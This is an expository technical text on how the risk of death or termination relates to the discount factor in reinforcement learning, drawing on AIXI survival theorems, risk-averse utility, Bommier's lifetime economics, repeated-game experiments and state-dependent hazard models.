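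Every risky environment has a safe twin, in which the agent cannot die and the remaining probabilities are scaled up to add to 1. Theorem 10 compares the agent's belief in the true, risky environment with its belief in the safe twin. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment by the probability of surviving that step, so these odds can fall but never rise.

Suppose the hazard in the risky environment is 0.01 per step, and the agent starts out believing it is equally likely to be in that environment or its safe twin. If it survives 1,000 steps, it favours the safe twin by about 23,000 to 1. Only about 1 agent in 23,000 survives that long in the risky environment, but every one that does wrongly concludes that it is in the safe twin. The theorem requires the safe twin to be among the environments the agent considers.

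Theorem 11 shows that, with AIXI's own starting weights and a computable true environment, the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to zero on the path it actually takes, whatever the true risk. The proof shows that the squared differences between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe twin have a finite expected sum. The differences must therefore shrink to zero, and in the safe twin the probability of death is always zero. Under a constant hazard no agent lives forever, so in that case the theorem is best read as describing how the estimate moves towards zero in the few agents that live very long.

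The agent's beliefs about actions it has not tried need not change. In an example from the paper, one action is perfectly safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. An agent that always takes the safe action would observe the same things in the risky environment and in its safe twin, so the odds it assigns to the two would not change, and it can go on believing that the jump would kill it. (This agent avoids the cliff because its rewards are positive. If they were negative, an agent that knew about the cliff would jump.) An agent lowers its estimate of the chance of death by taking risks and surviving them, so the estimate is worst for the dangerous actions it takes most often.

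### Learning from many episodes

Measuring a hazard therefore requires records of many lives, including how they ended. In *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023) study a learner that goes through many episodes with lengths drawn from a fixed distribution, such as the lengths of users' visits to an online platform. The learner observes each episode's length only when the episode ends.

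The right weight for each reward is the probability of surviving to receive it. Mandal and colleagues also require the average episode length, which is the sum of these weights, to be finite. This excludes the hyperbolic weights that an unknown hazard can produce, because their sum is infinite.

Their algorithm does not need to know the distribution in advance. It estimates the survival probabilities from the lengths seen so far and updates them after blocks of episodes, each block twice as long as the one before. They measure its performance by regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. Under a constant hazard, with S states, A actions and T episodes, the regret is at most of the order of

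√(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The order is the same whether or not the learner knows γ at the start. The total grows only with the square root of T, so the average loss per episode goes to zero. Long lives are harder to learn from, however: going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 makes the bound about 32 times as large.

Treating every episode as average in length can reduce reward. In a small simulated taxi task with γ = 0.95, where episodes last 20 steps on average, a standard method that assumed every episode lasted exactly 20 steps lost more reward than the new algorithm.

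Like the equivalence, the method fails if the learner can influence how long an episode lasts. For example, if moving faster makes robots break sooner, a survival curve measured on slow robots will be wrong for fast ones.

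## Equal averages, different risks

Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step and has a 0.01 chance of dying at each step, whatever it does. Its total reward, T, has a mean of 100. An immortal robot that discounts the same rewards at γ = 0.99 has a return of exactly 100 on every run. The averages are equal, as the theorem implies, but the mortal robot's total falls between 90 and 110 on only about 8 percent of runs.

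### The spread of a mortal robot's returns

A total of n has probability 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1), so the most likely total is 1. The variance is (1−h)/h² = 9,900, so the standard deviation is 99.5, about as large as the mean of 100. The median is 69, because the chance of surviving 69 steps is just under one half. The 5th percentile is 6. About 5 percent of robots collect 299 or more, and these few long lives raise the mean enough that 63 percent of robots end with 100 or less.

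When the rewards themselves are random, both returns vary, but by different amounts. Let each reward have mean m and variance v, independently of the others. The discounted return then has variance v/(1−γ²), while the mortal robot's total has variance

v/(1−γ) + m²γ/(1−γ)².

At γ = 0.99 these come to 50.3v and 100v + 9,900m². The m² term comes from the uncertain length of life. Even if the rewards average zero, the mortal robot's variance is about twice as large. Discounting multiplies a reward by γ^t and therefore its variance by γ^(2t), whereas the risk of death leaves the reward at full size and only makes it less likely to arrive.

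### Exponential utility and a reversed choice

None of this matters to an agent that maximizes its expected total. A common model of an agent that does care is exponential utility, which scores a total return G as −e^(−αG). The positive number α measures risk aversion. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the agent values as highly as the gamble:

CE = −(1/α) ln E[e^(−αG)].

In reinforcement-learning papers, the same quantity is called the entropic risk measure. At α = 0.01, an even chance of 0 or 100 has a certainty equivalent of 38, compared with an average of 50. As α approaches zero, the certainty equivalent approaches the average.

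For the mortal robot, summing over all possible lengths of life gives

E[e^(−αT)] = h e^(−α) / (1 − (1−h)e^(−α)),

which is about 0.499 for h = 0.01 and α = 0.01. The certainty equivalent is −100 × ln 0.499, or about 69.6.

Suppose each robot can instead take a single payment of 95 at the first step, with nothing afterwards. The payment comes before any risk of death, so it is certain, and the mortal robot prefers it to a life worth 69.6. The mortal robot takes the payment whenever α exceeds about 0.0011. The discounting robot compares a certain 95 with a certain 100, so it keeps the stream of rewards however risk-averse it is.

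Risk aversion can also change which policy is best. In Pathworld with a hazard of 0.1, the first path gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the second gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.656. With risk aversion α = 1, the certainty equivalents are 0.841 and 0.838, so the first path is narrowly better. At α = 1.5 they are 0.80 and 0.65. A discounting agent treats the two discounted rewards as certain, so it takes the second path at every α.

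Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, use a one-state example to prove that discounting and random termination differ under risk aversion. Each step gives a reward of −0.2, and the process continues with probability 0.9. Without risk aversion, the discounted and mortal agents both have a value of −2. The discounted agent's value stays at −2 at every level of risk aversion α, while the mortal agent's certainty equivalent falls to about −2.9 at α = 0.3 and −6.1 at α = 0.5. Above about α = 0.53 it is minus infinity, because the weight given to the losses of a long life grows faster with each step than the probability of living that long shrinks. Su and colleagues conclude that a discount factor is the wrong way to model random termination when the objective is risk-averse.

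### Variance, quantiles and tail averages

Other risk measures also differ between the two robots. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) lists several. Value-at-risk is a quantile of the return, such as its 5th percentile. Conditional value-at-risk is the average return over a worst fraction of runs, such as the worst 5 percent. For the discounting robot, both are 100. For the mortal robot, the 5th percentile is 6 and the average of the worst 5 percent is 3. A designer who trains with γ = 0.99 and then checks the 5th percentile of the discounted return learns nothing about early deaths, because the simulation doesn't include them.

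A mean-variance criterion subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. For small α it approximates the certainty equivalent, as the expansion in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) shows:

CE ≈ mean − (α/2) × variance.

At α = 0.01 this gives the mortal robot 100 − 49.5 = 50.5, well short of 69.6, so α is already too large for the approximation. The error grows if the robot earns 2 per step. Its mean doubles to 200, but its variance quadruples and its score falls to 2. It then ranks below the robot that earns 1 per step, although it earns twice as much in a life of any given length. Under exponential utility its value is about 110, so it correctly ranks higher.

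One might hope to repair the discounted objective by measuring risk at every step. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) distinguishes objectives that apply a risk measure once, to the whole return, from recursive ones that apply it at each step to the rewards still to come. But in the discounted model of the robot, nothing is uncertain at any step, so the recursive value is still 100. If death is a state and there is no discounting, the recursive equation for exponential utility is

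V = 1 − (1/α) ln(0.01 + 0.99 e^(−αV)),

and its solution is 69.6 again. The repair therefore works only if death is in the model as an event. Current work, such as *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026), still combines a discount factor with a risk measure. That is a consistent objective if γ represents impatience. If γ represents mortality, the agent is cautious about every risk except death.

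The two kinds of agent also differ in how their caution changes over time. At γ = 0.99, a gamble for 10 cans that lies 69 steps ahead counts as a gamble for only 5 in the discounted return. The agent treats it almost as if its risk aversion had halved, so its best policy may become bolder as the run goes on. Su and colleagues report that with exponential utility, the best discounted policy may depend on the time step, while the best policy for an undiscounted process that ends at random can stay the same throughout. Rewards already collected don't affect the choice under exponential utility, because they multiply the utility of every future by the same factor. With value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk, the best policy may depend on the past in both settings.

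### Risk in the length of a life

Economists face the same problem when they model how people spend and save over an uncertain lifetime. Their standard model, which Yaari proposed in 1965, adds up the utility of consumption at each age, weighted by the probability of being alive and by a factor for time preference. Bommier (2006), in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice*, argues that this approach makes the strong assumption that people are risk-neutral about how long they live.

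If every year of life is worth 1 and people have no time preference, the utility of a life is its length, so a certain 80 years is worth as much as an even chance of 60 or 100. Making the utility of consumption more sharply curved does not change this, because with steady consumption each year still adds the same amount. Time preference makes the certain 80 years preferable, but only because later years count for less. If each year counts 2 percent less than the one before, the certain 80 years are worth 40.1 and the gamble 39.2.

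Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, isolates the attitude to risk with a choice between two lotteries over two periods. In the first lottery, a coin flip determines which period is good and which is bad. In the second, it determines whether both are good or both are bad. Someone with additive preferences is indifferent between the lotteries, whatever their time preference. Someone who is "temporally risk-averse" chooses the first, to avoid the risk of two bad periods. Since death removes all later periods at once, this attitude should matter a great deal for mortality.

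Bommier's alternative has no time preference at all. It adds up the utility of a whole life and then applies an increasing function φ to the sum. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as the sum grows, the person is temporally risk-averse. Exponential utility is one such function, and for the robot that earns 1 per step it gives a simple result. The value of a small extra reward t steps ahead is proportional to

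E[1{T > t} e^(−αT)],

which shrinks by a factor of (1−h)e^(−α) with each step of delay. With h and α both at 0.01, the factor is 0.980. The robot therefore discounts small extra rewards at about 2 percent per step, although its hazard is only 1 percent. An early reward arrives in short lives as well as long ones, and the short lives are where the robot most needs it. Bommier gives the same intuition for people: someone who cannot avoid the risk of dying young should at least avoid a life that is both short and poor.

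An observed discount factor of 0.98 may therefore come from a hazard of 0.02 with no risk aversion, or from a hazard of 0.01 with some risk aversion. In the second case, β, the part of the discount not due to mortality, is also a response to the risk of death.

The two models also predict different effects when mortality falls. Suppose the robot faces a 0.01 chance of death only once, right after its first reward, and then collects exactly 100 more rewards if it survives. An additive agent discounts small extra rewards after the danger by 1 percent. With α = 0.01, the risk-averse exponential agent discounts them by 2.7 percent, because death at that point would leave it with a total of only 1. Removing the danger reduces both discounts to zero, so the exponential agent's discount falls by almost three times as much. In *Aversion for early death and the structure of time preference*, Bommier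 (2001) finds in simulations that, with realistic human mortality, the extra discounting looks more hyperbolic than exponential.

Being risk-neutral about how long people live also affects which lives a safety programme saves. In *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, Bommier and Villeneuve (2008) estimate that current practice gives too little weight to reducing the mortality of the young. They estimate that correcting this would make a bigger difference than switching from counting lives saved to counting years of life saved.

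*Evidence on individual preferences for longevity risk* (2015), a survey of Americans, found that roughly 75 percent of respondents were not neutral towards risk in the length of life, a category that covers both people who dislike the risk and people who like it. This is evidence against a model in which every year counts equally. It is weaker evidence against additive preferences in general, since time preference alone would make a person choose a certain 80 years over a gamble with the same average.

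### The case for adding rewards up

Bommier proves that, under a single fixed pattern of mortality, his model can approximate any additive preferences with non-negative time preference as closely as one likes. He uses this to show that his model has at least as much empirical support as Yaari's. The result is also an argument for the additive model, because a forecaster who works with one unchanging mortality pattern loses nothing by using it. The argument doesn't apply when the forecaster asks what would happen if mortality changed.

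Additive values are also easier to compute. A robot that has collected 500 cans and one that has collected 5 face the same decision if they are in the same state, so the Bellman equation needs only the current state. With most choices of φ, the robot's attitude to risk depends on what it has already collected, so the state has to include the running total. Exponential utility is an exception, which helps explain its popularity.

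The owner of many robots has another reason to care only about averages. A thousand robots with independent lifetimes earn 100,000 in total on average, with a standard deviation of about 3,100, or 3 percent. Suppose the owner's risk aversion is 0.00001, a thousand times smaller than before because a thousand times as much is at stake. Each robot's life is then worth 99.95 to the owner, and discounting at 0.99 gives almost exactly the right answer.

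This holds only if the robots die independently. If one software fault would stop all thousand robots at the same step, the owner's total is a thousand times one robot's total, and the certainty equivalent falls back to 69.6 per robot.

### Random endings in the laboratory

Experimenters who study infinitely repeated games depend on the equivalence. Since no session can last forever, they usually let the game continue with a fixed probability after each round and treat that probability as the players' discount factor. This assumes that people respond to a random ending as they would to shrinking payoffs.

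Whether risk aversion spoils the method depends on how the experimenter pays. Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo (2012), in *Payment schemes in infinite-horizon experimental games*, compare paying for all rounds, for the last round only, and for one round picked at random. Payment for all rounds reproduces discounting only if the players are risk-neutral. Payment for the last round reproduces it for any attitude to risk, because the expected utility of that payment is 1−γ times the discounted sum of the player's utilities for each round's money. Uncertainty about the total across rounds doesn't matter because the player isn't paid that total.

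Paying for one round picked at random puts too much weight on the present, because the first round can be picked in every game, while later rounds can be picked only in longer games. With a continuation probability of 0.75, the second round has only 46 percent of the first round's weight, instead of the 75 percent that discounting would give it. Repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments by Sherstyuk and colleagues support these predictions. Behaviour did not differ between payment for all rounds and payment for the last round, so risk aversion over the total payment seems to have little effect at stakes of this size.

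Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, looked more directly at discounting and random endings. They had 192 students at New York University play the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earned 40 points if both cooperated and 20 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 48 and the cooperator 12. Defecting therefore earns more in any single round, but the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation if future rounds count for enough. In theory, a discount factor above 0.29 suffices, and the experiment used 0.75. After 12 games, each against a randomly chosen partner, the students played 6 more in which mutual cooperation earned each player only 24. Sustaining steady mutual cooperation would then require a discount factor above 0.86.

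Each student played under one of four methods:

- Under random termination, the game continued after each round with probability 0.75.
- Under discounting followed by random termination, payoffs shrank by a quarter per round over four certain rounds. After that they stopped shrinking, and the game continued with probability 0.75 per round.
- Under block termination, students played blocks of four rounds and learned only at the end of a block whether the game had already ended. Rounds after the ending did not count.
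- Under discounting followed by a coordination game, one final choice replaced everything after the fourth round.

The percentages of cooperative choices were as follows.

| Method | Reward 40, first round | Reward 40, all rounds | Reward 24, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random termination | 75 | 65 | 20 |
| Discounting, then random termination | 53 | 47 | 25 |
| Block termination | 61 | 41 | 18 |
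| Discounting, then coordination game | 68 | 57 | 18 |

Under all four methods, cooperation fell sharply when theory no longer supported it. But students cooperated much less in the first round when the game began with discounting than when it could end at any time. Fréchette and Yuksel estimate that 26 percent of students always defected under discounting followed by random termination, compared with 14 percent under random termination alone. The share using the harshest form of retaliation, defecting forever after the partner's first defection, fell from 32 to 10 percent.

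The 22-point gap in first-round cooperation doesn't measure the effect of discounting alone. Games that began with discounting lasted seven rounds on average instead of four, and they could still end at random later. Block termination involved no discounting, yet first-round cooperation was 14 points lower than under ordinary random termination. Some of the gap may therefore come from the length of play or the way the experimenters presented the game. The different rates are consistent with the theorem, because both cooperation and defection are stable outcomes in theory at this discount factor.

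The coordination game failed in a different way. Under the three methods with random endings, experienced players were 62 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the fifth round after mutual cooperation in the first than after their partner had defected. Under the coordination method, the difference was only 3 points. Students had come to treat the last choice as a separate game, so they no longer used it to reward or punish earlier choices.

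*How Long is Forever in the Laboratory?* (2021), a later experiment, compared three ways of running an endless economy in which participants use money, and found less difference between methods, with similar behaviour in all three. The prisoner's dilemma may be unusually sensitive to the method because each player's best choice depends heavily on a guess about one other person.

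## When the risk of death depends on states and actions

A designer who cares only about average return can ignore how widely a mortal robot's returns vary, but cannot ignore a hazard that depends on what the robot does. If a robot is more likely to break when driving fast over rubble than when driving slowly over carpet, no single γ gives the right average for both, so each state and action needs its own hazard, h(s,a).

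### A discount factor for each state and action

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s. It receives r(s,a) for certain, because the reward comes before the risk of death. It then dies with probability h(s,a), which leaves it with nothing more to gain. Otherwise it lands in a new state s′, where it can expect V(s′). With β again standing for the part of the discount unrelated to death, here time preference, the value of taking a in s is

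Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β [h(s,a) × 0 + (1−h(s,a)) E[V(s′)]]
= r(s,a) + β(1−h(s,a)) E[V(s′)],

where the expectation covers only the runs in which the agent survives the step. The factor β(1−h(s,a)) is a state-dependent discount. To find the weight of a reward t steps ahead, one multiplies the discounts of all the steps before it, so two routes of equal length can give the same reward different weights. If h is the same everywhere, the product is γ^t again, with γ = β(1−h).

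Now compare two actions, a and b, that lead a surviving agent to the same states with the same probabilities. Subtracting one value from the other gives

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = r(s,a) − r(s,b) − β [h(s,a) − h(s,b)] E[V(s′)].

Under a constant γ the continuation values cancel, and only the difference in reward remains. The missing term is the extra hazard times the discounted continuation value, so the error is largest for an agent that has a lot to lose. With β = 1, one extra percentage point of hazard costs 0.1 if the continuation value is 10, and 10 if it is 1,000. (If the continuation value is negative, the extra hazard counts as a gain, so it matters where the designer puts the zero of the reward scale.)

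### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose a robot can work carefully or fast. Careful work gives a reward of 1 per step with a hazard of 0.001. Fast work gives a reward of 1.5 per step with a hazard of 0.02. There is no time preference, so β = 1. A robot that always works carefully lives for 1,000 steps on average and collects a total reward of 1,000. One that always works fast lives for 50 steps on average and collects 75.

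A constant γ values careful work at 1/(1−γ) and fast work at 1.5/(1−γ). Fast work therefore comes out 50 percent better at every γ, and fitting γ to mortality data doesn't help:

| Source of γ | γ | Value of careful work | Value of fast work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of careful robots | 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Equal numbers of careful and fast steps | 0.9895 | 95 | 143 |
| Deaths of fast robots | 0.98 | 50 | 75 |
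| Separate hazards | none | 1,000 | 75 |

Once all the robots work fast, the designer may never notice the mistake, because the model is wrong only about careful work, which no robot does any more. From the robots' records, the designer estimates a γ of 0.98, and the model correctly predicts that each robot will earn 75 on average.

A robot with a continuation value of 1,000 gains 0.5 from a single fast step and loses 0.019 × 1,000 = 19. The gain and loss are equal at a continuation value of 0.5/0.019, or about 26.3, and below that the robot should work fast. If its job ends after a fixed number of steps, it should work carefully until the last 22 and fast from then on. Strong time preference also favors fast work, because later rewards count for less. If β is below about 0.964, the robot should always work fast.

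### The order of events in a perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a smaller example, which they call the "perilous" environment. At each step the agent picks 1 or 2 and receives that number as its reward, but picking 2 also ends the run with probability 1/2. The rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that always picks 1 has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. For an agent that always picks 2, each further step brings a factor of 1/2 from the discount and another 1/2 from survival, so its value is

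2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

Without the danger it would be 2.

The series begins with 1/4 because, in this example, the run can end before the agent receives that step's reward. If the reward came first, the series would be 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, and always picking 2 would be worth 4/3, more than the safe policy. The order matters this much because the hazard is so high. Putting death first lowers the careful robot's value only from 1,000 to 999, and the fast robot's only from 75 to 73.5.

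Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that the missing probability in such an environment has to mean death, since it may only mean that a hypothesis has stopped making predictions. They consider a pessimistic rule that assigns the worst possible rewards to the missing probability. In the perilous environment the worst reward is 1, so the rule credits the agent with 1 per step after the run ends, and always picking 2 is again worth 4/3. The risky policy is therefore worse only if rewards stop when the run ends.

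### Time preference, exogenous hazard and controllable hazard

A discount can contain time preference β, an exogenous hazard h₀ and a controllable hazard h_c(s,a). If the two kinds of danger strike independently, the full discount is

β (1−h₀) (1−h_c(s,a)).

The agent can't change β or h₀, so a modeller may combine them into a single constant, γ = β(1−h₀). The controllable hazard has to stay separate.

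*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* treats the risk that a firm will fail because of new regulations or changing tastes as part of the time value of rewards, although this risk is really a hazard. The label makes no difference as long as the risk is constant and the firm cannot affect it. But a firm that can adapt its products has some control over the risk.

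Insurance mathematics often keeps the two apart. In *Bayesian Dividend Optimization and Finite Time Ruin Probabilities* (2016), a company pays dividends at a rate u until its reserves reach zero at time τ. The company maximizes

E[∫ e^(−δs) u_s ds], from time 0 to τ,

where δ is a constant rate of time preference. The dividends themselves drain the reserves and so bring τ closer. If the model replaced ruin with a higher δ, the best policy would be to pay the largest possible dividend all the time, because nothing in the model would make that dangerous.

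A modeller can also count the same hazard twice. Suppose a machine has a 1 percent chance of failing at each step, and a designer sets γ = 0.99 to account for this. A colleague then adds a failure state to the simulator, which the machine enters with the same probability. The weight of a reward is now multiplied by 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 at each step, so the implied mean life is 1/0.0199, or about 50 steps instead of 100.

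Counting the risk of death twice can also change a decision. Suppose the simulator already includes the correct hazards for careful and fast work, and the designer adds γ = 0.95 out of habit. Careful work is then worth 19.6 and fast work 21.7, so the robot works fast.

Dividing γ by the probability, at each step, of surviving the simulated deaths avoids counting those deaths twice. If machines fail at 1 percent of steps, and the simulator reproduces the falls that cause failure at 0.6 percent of steps, the remaining discount is 0.99/0.994, or about 0.996.

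### Discounts on transitions

Sometimes the danger depends on where an action leads as well as on the action itself. White (2016), in *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning*, therefore attaches the discount to a whole transition, γ(s,a,s′). The Bellman equation for an action becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) γ(s,a,s′) V(s′).

Discounts on transitions also handle the version of the can-collecting robot that can die while searching or recharging. A search that leaves the battery high has a discount of 1, a search that drains it has 0.5 because half of those searches are fatal, and recharging has 0.9:

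V(high) = 2 + 0.8 V(high) + 0.2 × 0.5 V(low)
V(low) = 0.9 V(high).

The solution is again 18.2 for a high battery, but now the original transition probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 can stay in place.

White's own purpose is to separate the task from the environment. In one example, an agent walks along a chain of three states and receives a reward of -1 per step. The task ends when the agent goes right from the third state, which returns it to the first. Setting the discount to 0 on that transition and to 1 everywhere else ends the sum of rewards there without an absorbing state. A discount of 0 attached to the first state would not work, because it would also end the sum whenever the agent walked left from the second state.

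In another example, a taxi collects a passenger and is penalized for every turn, with the penalty doubled when the passenger is on board. If the discount is 0 at the pickup, the taxi makes fewer turns beforehand but has to make more heavily penalized ones afterwards, for a total reward of −8. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it approaches from a better direction and gets −7.7. As a survival probability, 0.1 would mean that the taxi had a 90% chance of being destroyed at each pickup. But White chose the number to divide a trip into parts, and the taxi in the example is never in danger.

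### When the equation has one solution

As in Shapley's games, the Bellman equation still has only one solution when the discounts differ, provided none exceeds some number c below 1. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *AdaGamma* for a finite process whose discount varies with the state.

Trouble starts when β = 1 and some actions carry no hazard at all. Suppose a robot has a charging dock where it earns nothing and can't break. It can stay there, or go out for one fast step and come back. The equation for its value at the dock is

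V = max(V, 1.5 + 0.98 V).

The true value is 75, but every number above 75 also solves the equation. A learning program that starts with an estimate of 500 compares 500 for staying with 1.5 + 490 = 491.5 for going out. Staying has the higher value, so the program keeps its estimate, and the robot stays at the dock forever and earns nothing.

For a fixed policy, not every step has to be dangerous. White assumes a finite number of states and actions, a single long-run pattern of visits, and a policy that takes at least one transition with a discount below 1. If the policy keeps returning to every state, it takes that transition again and again, and the weight of distant rewards goes to zero. A robot that always goes out from the dock meets this condition, but for one that always stays there, the value equation is V = V, which any number satisfies. To guarantee a unique solution for the best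 policy, one can set β below 1 or rule out policies that let the agent live forever.

### Adding up the hazard along a path

In continuous time, the hazard is a rate λ(x,u) that depends on the state x and the control u. In a short time Δ, the agent dies with probability of about λ(x,u)Δ. Multiplying the survival probabilities of many short intervals gives the exponential of a sum, so the probability of surviving to time t along a given path is

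exp(−∫ λ(X_s,u_s) ds), from 0 to t.

If the agent also has a time preference at rate δ, the value of a policy is

V(x) = E[∫ exp(−∫ (δ + λ(X_s,u_s)) ds) r(X_t,u_t) dt],

where the inner integral runs from 0 to t and the outer one from 0 to infinity. Suppose a robot spends three hours indoors at a rate of 0.01 per hour and one hour outdoors at 0.2. The total is 0.23, so it survives all four hours with probability 0.79. A constant rate of 0.0575 per hour gives the same result at the end of the trip. But a reward at the end of the third hour has a true weight of 0.97, and the constant rate gives it only 0.84.

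The Feynman–Kac formula connects this expectation with a differential equation. For a fixed policy,

0 = r(x,u) + LV(x) − (δ + λ(x,u)) V(x),

where LV is the average rate at which the value changes as the state moves. If the agent can choose u, it picks the control that makes the right-hand side largest, which turns this into the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. The product λV is the continuous-time form of the term that a constant γ leaves out. For careful and fast work, the state never changes and δ is zero, so the equation reads

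0 = max(1 − 0.001 V, 1.5 − 0.02 V).

Its solution is V = 1,000. At that value, careful work gives 0 and fast work gives −18.5. One fast step in the discrete version has the same net loss, 19 − 0.5 = 18.5.

*Smooth solutions to discounted reward control problems with unbounded discount rate* (2016) studies objectives of this form, in which the rate depends on both state and control. The exponent has a plus sign, so a hazard would enter as a negative rate. *Optimal Harvesting under Stochastic Control* (2026) also derives a Feynman–Kac representation, but with a constant rate. That rate would have to rise with the harvest to include the risk that heavy harvesting ends the business.

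A discount rate can depend on the control even when the model includes no deaths. *Environmental management and restoration under unified risk and uncertainty* (2023) adds such a rate to a constant δ. The added rate is never negative and comes from uncertainty about the model. An imaginary opponent distorts the probabilities against the manager, and the added rate depends on the distortion.

### Variable discounts from preferences and from learning

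*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) derives a state-dependent discount from seven axioms about rational preference, without any assumption about death. The agent has preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy, and the standard axioms of expected utility give each pair a utility U. The discount comes from the axiom of dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to rank future plans the same way just before an action as just after it, when it doesn't yet know which state the action has led to.

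Two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. The utility before the action must therefore have the form

U(s,a) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) E[U(s′)].

The added constant R(s,a) serves as the reward and the factor Γ(s,a) as the discount. The axioms don't require Γ to be the same for every state and action. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes this as a case for discounts that depend on state and action, since a fixed discount can't express all the preferences we might consider rational.

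Pitis allows Γ to be greater than 1 in places, provided that distant rewards lose their influence in the long run. Γ is therefore more general than a survival probability, which can't be greater than 1. *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs* (Feinberg and Huang, 2015) mentions models in which a factor greater than 1 has a physical meaning. In a branching process, one individual can leave several successors, and a factor of 1.1 means the population grows by 10 percent on average.

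Wang and colleagues use a variable discount for another purpose, to decide how much weight to give the learner's estimate of the next state's value. Their method, AdaGamma, trains a small neural network to choose a discount between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. Training adjusts γ(s) to bring r + γ(s)V(s′) close to a return measured over several steps. A simpler training goal, the squared one-step error, fails because the network can reduce the error by changing the target it is supposed to match. In their test, training on that error produced almost the same discount in every state.

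AdaGamma handles actual endings separately, by setting the continuation value to zero when a run is over, so a low γ(s) doesn't mean that the state is deadly. On a simulated safety task, one version of the method did reduce the average safety cost, from 52.5 with a fixed γ to 29.4. But the reported spreads were about 41 and 19, and better value estimates could explain the reduction even if the network learned nothing about danger.

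### Restoring a constant discount factor

Defenders of a constant γ can reply that a process with unequal hazards is often equivalent to another process with a single discount factor. Pitis proves one such result. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, there is exactly one reward function that preserves the optimal utilities. It is

R′(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γ E[U*(s′)],

where U*(s,a) is the utility of taking a once and acting optimally afterwards.

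For the robot that can work carefully or fast, U* is 1,000 for careful work and 981.5 for one fast step followed by careful work. With γ = 0.99, the new rewards are 1,000 − 990 = 10 and 981.5 − 990 = −8.5. The robot now works carefully, as it should, because the reward includes the effect of the extra hazard. But calculating these rewards requires knowing the optimal utilities, which means solving the original problem first.

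Pitis points out that the values of other policies are also wrong. Always working fast is worth 75 in the original problem and −8.5/0.01 = −850 in the new one. Suppose the robot can also idle, which earns no reward in the original problem and has the same hazard as careful work. Its new reward is 999 − 990 = 9, so idling forever has a value of 900. A robot that hasn't yet discovered careful work would conclude that idling is far better than working fast.

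The Hoffman–Veinott transformation is a stronger reply because it preserves the ranking of all policies from any given state. Feinberg and Huang trace it to work by Veinott, who credited the idea to Alan Hoffman. It requires a limit on the agent's expected life that holds for every policy and every starting state. Let μ(s) be the longest expected life that any policy can achieve from state s, and let K be the largest of these numbers. Let q(s′|s,a) be the probability of surviving the step and landing in s′. Then choose any constant γ̃ from (K−1)/K up to but not including 1, and define

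r̃(s,a) = r(s,a)/μ(s)
p̃(s′|s,a) = q(s′|s,a) μ(s′) / (γ̃ μ(s)).

Any probability left over goes to a dead state with zero reward. This leftover is never negative. The present step accounts for one step of the expected life μ(s), so the expected life after it, which is the sum of q(s′|s,a)μ(s′) over s′, is at most μ(s)−1. The new probabilities therefore add up to at most (K−1)/(Kγ̃), which is no more than 1.

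To see why the transformation works, start with the undiscounted equation for a policy, V(s) = r(s,a) + Σ q(s′|s,a)V(s′), and write V(s) as μ(s)Ṽ(s). Dividing by μ(s) gives

Ṽ(s) = r̃(s,a) + γ̃ Σ p̃(s′|s,a) Ṽ(s′),

which is a Bellman equation with a constant discount factor. The original value of every policy is μ(s) times its new value, so the best actions are the same. Feinberg and Huang also use the transformation to show that the original equation has only one bounded solution when such a K exists and the process meets some technical conditions. Feinberg and Huang (2017), in *Reduction of total-cost and average-cost MDPs with weakly continuous transition probabilities*, extend the method to a wider class of processes and apply it to managing an inventory.

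However, the new constant is no longer the hazard. Suppose a robot alternates between a warehouse with no danger and a yard with a hazard of 0.2. Its expected life is 10 steps from the warehouse and 9 from the yard, so K = 10, and γ̃ can be 0.9. Neither place has a hazard of 0.1. A reward of 1 becomes 1/10 in the warehouse and 1/9 in the yard. The chance of returning from the yard to the warehouse changes from 0.8 to

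0.8 × 10 / (0.9 × 9) = 0.988,

and the remaining 0.012 goes to the dead state. One could equally well choose γ̃ = 0.95 and get different transition probabilities, although the real robot is just as likely to break as before.

For careful and fast work, K is 1,000 and γ̃ can be 0.999. The rewards shrink to 0.001 and 0.0015. The discount now covers all of careful work's risk of death, but fast work has an extra risk, which becomes a transition to the dead state with probability 0.019. The new values are 1 and 0.075, and multiplying them by 1,000 gives the original values of 1,000 and 75. Careful work is still the better choice because of the extra risk of fast work.

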